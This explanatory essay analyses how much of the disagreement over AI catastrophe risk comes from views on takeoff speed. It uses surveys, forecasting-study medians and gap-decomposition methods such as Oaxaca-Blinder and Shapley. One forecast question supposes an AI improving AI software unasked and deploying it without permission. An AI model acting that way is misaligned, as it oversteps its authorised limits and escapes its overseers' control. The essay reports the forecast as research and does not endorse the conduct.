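*Deference on AI timelines* is an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of two forums where people discuss AI risk named those they deferred to most about when powerful AI would arrive. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, followed by Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The survey's organisers put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in what they called the Open Philanthropy cluster, because its members' views depend on similar assumptions.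 Someone who consults all three may therefore be getting much the same opinion three times.

Many respondents said they relied on their own judgement, which looks like evidence against the package explanation. But one commenter suspected that respondents didn't like to admit, even to themselves, that they had no independent view. The survey also covered only timelines, so it can't show whether people who adopt someone else's timeline also adopt their view of takeoff.

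The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest how workplaces might spread a package of beliefs. A doctoral student said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Researchers at AI companies said their leaders encouraged such discussions. But participants at the companies also said that committed believers often leave universities to join them, so some staff may already have held these views when they arrived. Company staff also see unreleased systems and fast progress firsthand, so they may be responding to better evidence. Skeptical participants pointed out that companies benefit from exaggerating what their AI can do because they need to impress investors.

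Field's earlier survey has the same ambiguity. Among participants who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Learning about alignment may make people worry, or worried people may read more about alignment. A random quarter of the participants read a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and others read different passages, but no text clearly changed participants' views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of any of the three explanations.

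The forecasting study gives one reason to doubt that beliefs about takeoff alone cause the other beliefs in the bundle. If they did, evidence of a takeoff should move people in the same direction. But the concerned participants split almost evenly over whether an economic boom would make them more or less worried. They must have interpreted the boom using other beliefs, which could have come from a deeper view, their peers or both.

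### People who break the pattern

Yudkowsky, the best-known representative of the Poets' bundle, doesn't fit their description. He shares their pessimism and their belief in fast takeoff, but he told the reviewer that he doesn't expect solutions on paper to work either. He wants humanity to stop and make people more intelligent before it tries again. The reviewer noted the difference but kept him among the Poets.

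Kokotajlo comes close to believing that progress will be gradual and disaster is likely. He put the risk at 65% in his review of Carlsmith's report, and he expects AI to advance continuously, though rapidly once it automates AI research. He is therefore an exception to the pattern only if "gradual" means without jumps rather than over decades.

A commenter on the review held a similar mix of views. The commenter expected smooth progress up to AGI, because computing hardware and investment change slowly. After that, they expected superintelligence within months, because AIs would think so much faster than people. These expectations have separate reasons behind them, so neither camp's label fits the commenter well.

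Christiano, the standard gradualist, is probably not another example, though some lists make him look like one. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts his estimate of doom at about 50%, but that figure probably includes other disasters. It is harder to find anyone prominent who expects AI to take decades to go from modest effects to superintelligence and still thinks a takeover is likely.

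By 2026 Christiano was a better example of the opposite combination, since he thought automated AI research could bring very rapid progress but put the risk over the next three years at 15%. In the forecasting study, the concerned participant Pascal gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI would improve AI software unasked and deploy the result without permission, while the skeptic Ash gave 10%. But Pascal put the risk of existential catastrophe at only 9%, and would raise it to 10% if an AI did this.

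The skeptic Flint gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI could follow written instructions to assemble a detailed model car. Yael, on the concerned side, gave 33%. Flint put the risk at 1.1% whether or not this happened. The forecast covers one ability, not takeoff as a whole, but it goes against the usual picture of skeptics as expecting robots to lag behind.

Combinations of beliefs that seem unusual may be fairly common. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both.

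These cases show that someone can consistently reject part of the bundle, but takeoff speed could still affect how worried these people are. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though many smokers never get it. Christiano says faster progress makes alignment harder, so his estimate might be far lower if he expected a slow takeoff. Pascal may have had another reason for optimism, such as confidence in how people would respond, that offset the danger of rapid progress.

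The exceptions count most against the idea that people always adopt the whole package, since neither Pascal nor Flint did. But both took part in an eight-week project in which they had to consider dozens of questions separately and explain their views to opponents. People who pick up their opinions from colleagues, without having to put a number on each one, may be much more likely to adopt the whole package.

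## How much of the gap can be assigned to takeoff

People can hold a belief about takeoff without the beliefs that usually accompany it, so we can ask how a disagreement about risk would change if one person adopted the other's view of takeoff and kept their own views on everything else. The answer depends on which person changes their mind and on how we measure the gap.

### The swap test

Anyone's estimate of the risk is an average over fast and slow takeoffs:

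risk = P(fast) × P(disaster if fast) + P(slow) × P(disaster if slow)

Take an invented pessimist and an invented moderate:

| | Chance of a fast takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 80% | 95% | 80% | 92% |
| Moderate | 30% | 40% | 12% | 20.4% |

The pessimist's and the moderate's risk estimates are 71.6 percentage points apart. If the moderate adopts the pessimist's 80% chance of a fast takeoff, the moderate's estimate rises to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 12%, or 34.4%, which closes 14 points, about 20% of the gap. If the pessimist adopts the moderate's 30% instead, the pessimist's estimate falls to 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80%, or 84.5%, which closes 7.5 points, about 10% of the gap.

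Each swap changes someone's probability of a fast takeoff by 50 percentage points. But the moderate thinks a fast takeoff is 28 points more likely to end in disaster than a slow one, while the pessimist puts the difference at only 15 points. The pessimist expects disaster either way, so changing their view of takeoff speed has less effect on their estimate of the risk.

The same thing happens if we turn the moderate into the pessimist one belief at a time. Takeoff accounts for 14 points of the 71.6-point gap if we change it first and 7.5 if we change it last. The other beliefs account for the remaining 57.6 or 64.1 points, respectively. There is no numerical reason to prefer either order.

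The conditional gap instead measures how far apart the two people would be if both knew whether takeoff would be fast or slow. It is 55 points if takeoff is fast, 23% less than the current gap, and 68 points if takeoff is slow, only 5% less.

### How economists divide a gap

Economists have the same problem with pay gaps. If men in an industry earn more than women, they may have more experience on average, or employers may pay them more for each year of it. The standard tool for separating these explanations is the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the difference between two groups' averages into a part that observable factors explain and a part that they don't (Flachaire and Picard, 2025, *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning*). The name joins a method popular in demography and sociology to one from labour economics, a combination that papers have only recently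 begun to use, according to *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023).

Jann (2024), in *Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition*, gives the simplest version of the formula. For the pay example, it amounts to this:

pay gap = (difference in experience) × (men's pay per year of experience) + (women's experience) × (difference in pay per year of experience)

In the dispute over AI, the chance of a fast takeoff corresponds to experience, and the extra risk that comes with a fast takeoff corresponds to pay per year. Takeoff explains 7.5 points (0.5 × 15) if the first term uses the pessimist's extra risk and 14 points (0.5 × 28) if it uses the moderate's, which are the same results as the two swaps. The method therefore measures how far one person's estimate would move if they held the other person's view of takeoff, and researchers have to choose whose estimate to move.

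Jann notes that some variants avoid this choice by adding a third term. Starting from the moderate, changing only the view of takeoff adds 14 points, and changing only the conditional risks adds 64.1. The sum is 78.1, which is 6.5 more than the full gap, so the third term is −6.5 points. It is negative because each change makes less difference once the other has been made. This method describes the overlap accurately but still doesn't assign it to either belief.

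More complicated methods can give worse answers. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, consider a jobs programme that helps people in one city more than in another. The cause could be the participants or the local labour market, and some common decompositions can attribute the difference to the wrong one. A simple check of a method is whether it assigns takeoff no share of the gap when two people already agree about takeoff. Both swaps pass, since swapping identical beliefs changes nothing.

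The Shapley method, from game theory, removes the dependence on order by averaging. It was designed to divide a team's winnings, and it gives each member the average of what they would add over every order in which the team could have assembled. With two beliefs there are only two orders, so takeoff's share is the average of 14 and 7.5 points, which is 10.75 points, or 15% of the gap.

In this simple case, the average is the amount by which the gap would shrink if the two people compromised on a 55% chance of a fast takeoff, halfway between their views. The pessimist's risk estimate would then be 88.25% and the moderate's 27.4%, leaving them 60.85 points apart, 10.75 fewer than before.

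The Shapley method divides the whole gap fairly when there is no reason to put one belief before another. If one belief causes the other, that is a reason to order them, and the average does not account for it.

### Percentage points or odds

The shares also depend on the scale. The calculation for Carlsmith's premises used logarithms of probabilities, which measure a gap as a ratio. Forecasters often prefer log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The invented pair gives these shares for takeoff:

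| Scale | Moderate adopts the pessimist's view | Pessimist adopts the moderate's view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Logarithm of probability | 35% | 6% | 20% |
| Log-odds | 19% | 20% | 19% |

On the log-odds scale, the order hardly matters. The moderate's swap roughly doubles the odds of disaster, from about 0.26 to 0.52, and the pessimist's swap roughly halves them, from 11.5 to 5.5. These changes are about the same size in log-odds, although the first is 14 percentage points and the second is 7.5. This near-agreement is a coincidence, and using log-odds doesn't generally make the order unimportant.

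Percentage points are better for measuring expected loss, because cutting the risk from 90% to 80% reduces that loss as much as cutting it from 20% to 10%. Log-odds are better for measuring how much evidence it would take to change a person's mind. Both scales are valid, so the share of the gap assigned to takeoff means little unless the scale is stated.

### A limit for Christiano and Yudkowsky

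The best-known dispute is between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano's older figures imply a risk of at most 60% after a fast takeoff, so even if he became certain that takeoff would be fast, his estimate would rise from 20% by at most 40 points. If Yudkowsky's estimate is 99%, they are 79 points apart, and this change could close at most about half the gap, or at most 30% of it in log-odds.

This limit is rough, and the true share could be much smaller. If Christiano thought fast and slow takeoffs were equally dangerous, the swap would not narrow the gap at all.

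The effect of the opposite swap is harder to calculate because Yudkowsky hasn't published a risk estimate for a slow takeoff. The figures here assume he is certain that takeoff will be fast. If he puts the risk after a slow takeoff at 95%, adopting Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff would lower his overall estimate to about 96% and close 3% of the gap. If he puts it at 30%, his overall estimate would fall to 53%, closing 58%. His position that his case doesn't depend on a fast takeoff suggests the smaller share, but confirming that would require a number from him.

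### The forecasting study's medians

The forecasting study's question about a boom (growth of more than 15% in any year by 2070) allows the same test on the gap between concerned participants and skeptics. The concerned group's median forecasts were a 43% chance of a boom, a 26% risk if it came and a 19.75% risk if it didn't. The skeptics' medians were a 2% chance of a boom, a 0.50% risk if it came and a 0.10% risk if it didn't.

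Rosenberg and colleagues didn't calculate a swap from these figures, so the arithmetic below is this reference's own. It treats each set of medians as one person's forecasts, although the medians come from different people. The overall risk is 22.4% for the composite concerned forecaster and 0.108% for the composite skeptic.

| Who changes their mind about growth | Change in their risk | Share of gap in percentage points | Share of gap in log-odds |
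|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic adopts 43% | 0.108% to 0.272% | 0.7% | 17% |
| Concerned forecaster adopts 2% | 22.4% to 19.9% | 11% | 3% |
| Average of the two | | 6% | 10% |

Which swap matters more depends on the scale. The skeptic's risk becomes two and a half times as large, which is a big change in log-odds but a rise of less than a fifth of a percentage point. The concerned forecaster's risk falls by 2.6 percentage points, which is a small change in log-odds. On either scale, most of the gap remains after either swap, even though the two composites are 41 percentage points apart on whether a boom will happen.

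### Four real forecasters

The composite forecasts obscure much of what individual participants think. Rosenberg and colleagues give detailed forecasts on the growth question for two concerned participants, Vincent and Stella, and two skeptics, Ash and Dean. From these, we can calculate the overall risks for Vincent and Stella and the no-boom risks for Ash and Dean.

| | Chance of a boom | Risk if there is a boom | Risk if there isn't | Overall risk |
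|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 30% |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 10% |
| Ash | 2% | 0.5% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Dean | 11% | 0.7% | 1.04% | 1% |

Vincent suspects that economically useful AI and AI that could end the world have a lot in common, so he would see a boom as a bad sign. Stella points out that the question's rules exclude output from AI that humans don't control, so a boom would mean that people had found a way to control very powerful AI. She thinks it would then take a rather contrived series of events for a later system to cause a catastrophe.

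Swapping their views on growth gives these shares in percentage points:

| Pair | Concerned participant adopts the skeptic's view | Skeptic adopts the concerned participant's view |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent and Ash | 51% | 0.5% |
| Vincent and Dean | 38% | −0.3% |
| Stella and Ash | −95% | 2% |
| Stella and Dean | −85% | −2% |

If Vincent shared Ash's doubts about a boom, about half of their disagreement would disappear. If Stella did, her risk estimate would rise from 10% to 19%, nearly doubling her distance from Ash. A negative share like Stella's means that the difference over growth hides part of the disagreement about risk. Her confidence in a boom is one of the things keeping her estimate close to the skeptics'.

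For Vincent and Ash, the order matters a lot when the gap is measured in percentage points, because even a large proportional change in Ash's estimate is tiny in absolute terms. When the gap is measured in log-odds, the two swaps close 15% and 14% of it.

These pairs aren't typical. Vincent and Stella interpret a boom in opposite ways, and Ash and Dean were the two skeptics for whom the question mattered most. Four other skeptics thought a boom would have no bearing on the risk, so changing their minds about growth would close none of the gap. Researchers could repeat the calculation for the other pairs with the Forecasting Research Institute's public data. The median share across pairs would be more informative than a share calculated from medians.

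The swap test also assumes that people can change one belief without changing others. In a discussion of takeoff, Dean argued that human-level AI wouldn't immediately lead to much faster progress, because data centres take years to build and chip makers probably couldn't produce even five times as many chips. If persuaded, Vincent might think a boom less likely and also expect people to have more time to respond if one came. The swap test counts only the first change, so if both occurred, Dean's argument would close more of the gap than the test shows.

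### When institutions carry the effect

To see how large such a side effect could be, suppose the moderate's estimates of the risk depend on whether society responds adequately:

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an adequate response | 70% | 30% |
| Risk if the response is adequate | 5% | 5% |
| Risk if it isn't | 28% | 55% |
| Overall risk | 12% | 40% |

The bottom row matches the invented moderate from the start, whose risk under a slow takeoff is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 28%, or 11.9%. Moving from a slow takeoff to a fast one raises the risk by 28 points. If takeoff is fast but the chance of an adequate response stays at 70%, the risk is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 55%, or only 20%. By this calculation, 8 of the 28 points are a direct effect of speed. The other 20, or 71% of the total, are an indirect effect, because a fast takeoff makes an adequate response by institutions less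 likely.

But the sizes of the direct and indirect effects also depend on which factor is changed first. If the chance of an adequate response falls to 30% while takeoff stays slow, the risk rises from 12% to 21%. Institutions then account for only 9 points, or about a third of the total, and speed adds the other 19. The order matters because an inadequate response raises the risk by 50 points in a fast takeoff but by only 23 in a slow one. Averaging the two orders attributes about half of the total to institutions.

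This means that a disagreement can be attributed to either crux. Suppose Nadia and Tom both accept every number in the table, but Nadia is certain that takeoff will be slow and Tom is certain that it will be fast. She puts the risk at 12% and he puts it at 40%. She also gives an adequate response from society a 70% chance, while he gives it 30%, so a questionnaire would record two disagreements, one about takeoff and one about society.

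If Tom persuades Nadia that takeoff will be fast, she will lower her expectations of society without further argument and the whole gap will close, so takeoff accounts for 100% of it. But suppose a new treaty convinces Tom that society has a 70% chance of responding well even to a fast takeoff. His risk then falls to 20%, and institutions account for 71% of the gap. The two shares total more than 100% because both include the 20 points that depend on takeoff and institutions together.

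Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. The one that assigns the whole gap to takeoff explains why Nadia and Tom disagree, because takeoff is the only belief on which they differed at the start. The other is more useful for deciding what to do about Tom's worry, since governments might be able to improve their response even if they can't slow AI down.

Tom's low opinion of institutions could also explain his view of takeoff. A good response might include halting a dangerous training run, so he might expect a fast takeoff because he thinks nobody will halt one. The share of the gap assigned to takeoff would then belong to institutions. The probabilities in the table could be the same either way, so they can't show which belief led to the other.

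### What a defensible share would require

Researchers would need each person's full set of estimates, not separate medians. For a yes-or-no question about takeoff and another about society's response, that means seven numbers:

- the chance of a fast takeoff
- the chance of an adequate response in a fast takeoff, and in a slow one
- the risk in each of the four combinations of speed and response

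Adding a question about sharp capability generalization would raise the total to 15. The forecasting study can't provide these numbers because it asked its questions one at a time. Researchers should also ask for both the risk given a yes and the risk given a no, instead of calculating one from the other.

The question's wording would have to specify how takeoff is measured. Byrnes's scenario, in which superintelligence appears in an ordinary economy, counts as slow if the question is about output growth, but might count as fast if it is about how quickly AI goes from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Rules like the one Stella noticed cause a different problem, because they make the question partly about control.

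The questions would also have to distinguish the two readings of "if" that the forecasting study left open. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers could ask how worried participants would be if something unrelated to alignment or politics, such as a sudden fall in the price of chips, had made takeoff fast. Only answers to such questions can support a claim that speed itself raises the risk. Researchers would then have to ask why each participant holds their view of takeoff, to find out whether doubts about institutions are among the reasons.

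A study of the dispute between pessimists and moderates would have to recruit both, with more people in each group than the forecasting study's 11. It should report both swaps for every pair, in percentage points and in log-odds, because the examples above show how much information can be lost in a single average.

Even complete answers would only show how people expect to change their minds. An experiment could test those expectations by giving a random half of the participants strong new evidence about takeoff and then asking everyone for all their estimates again. If the evidence changed that half's views on takeoff, researchers could see whether their risk estimates moved as far as the earlier answers implied, and whether their views on institutions also changed. The evidence would have to be more persuasive than the short texts in Field's survey.
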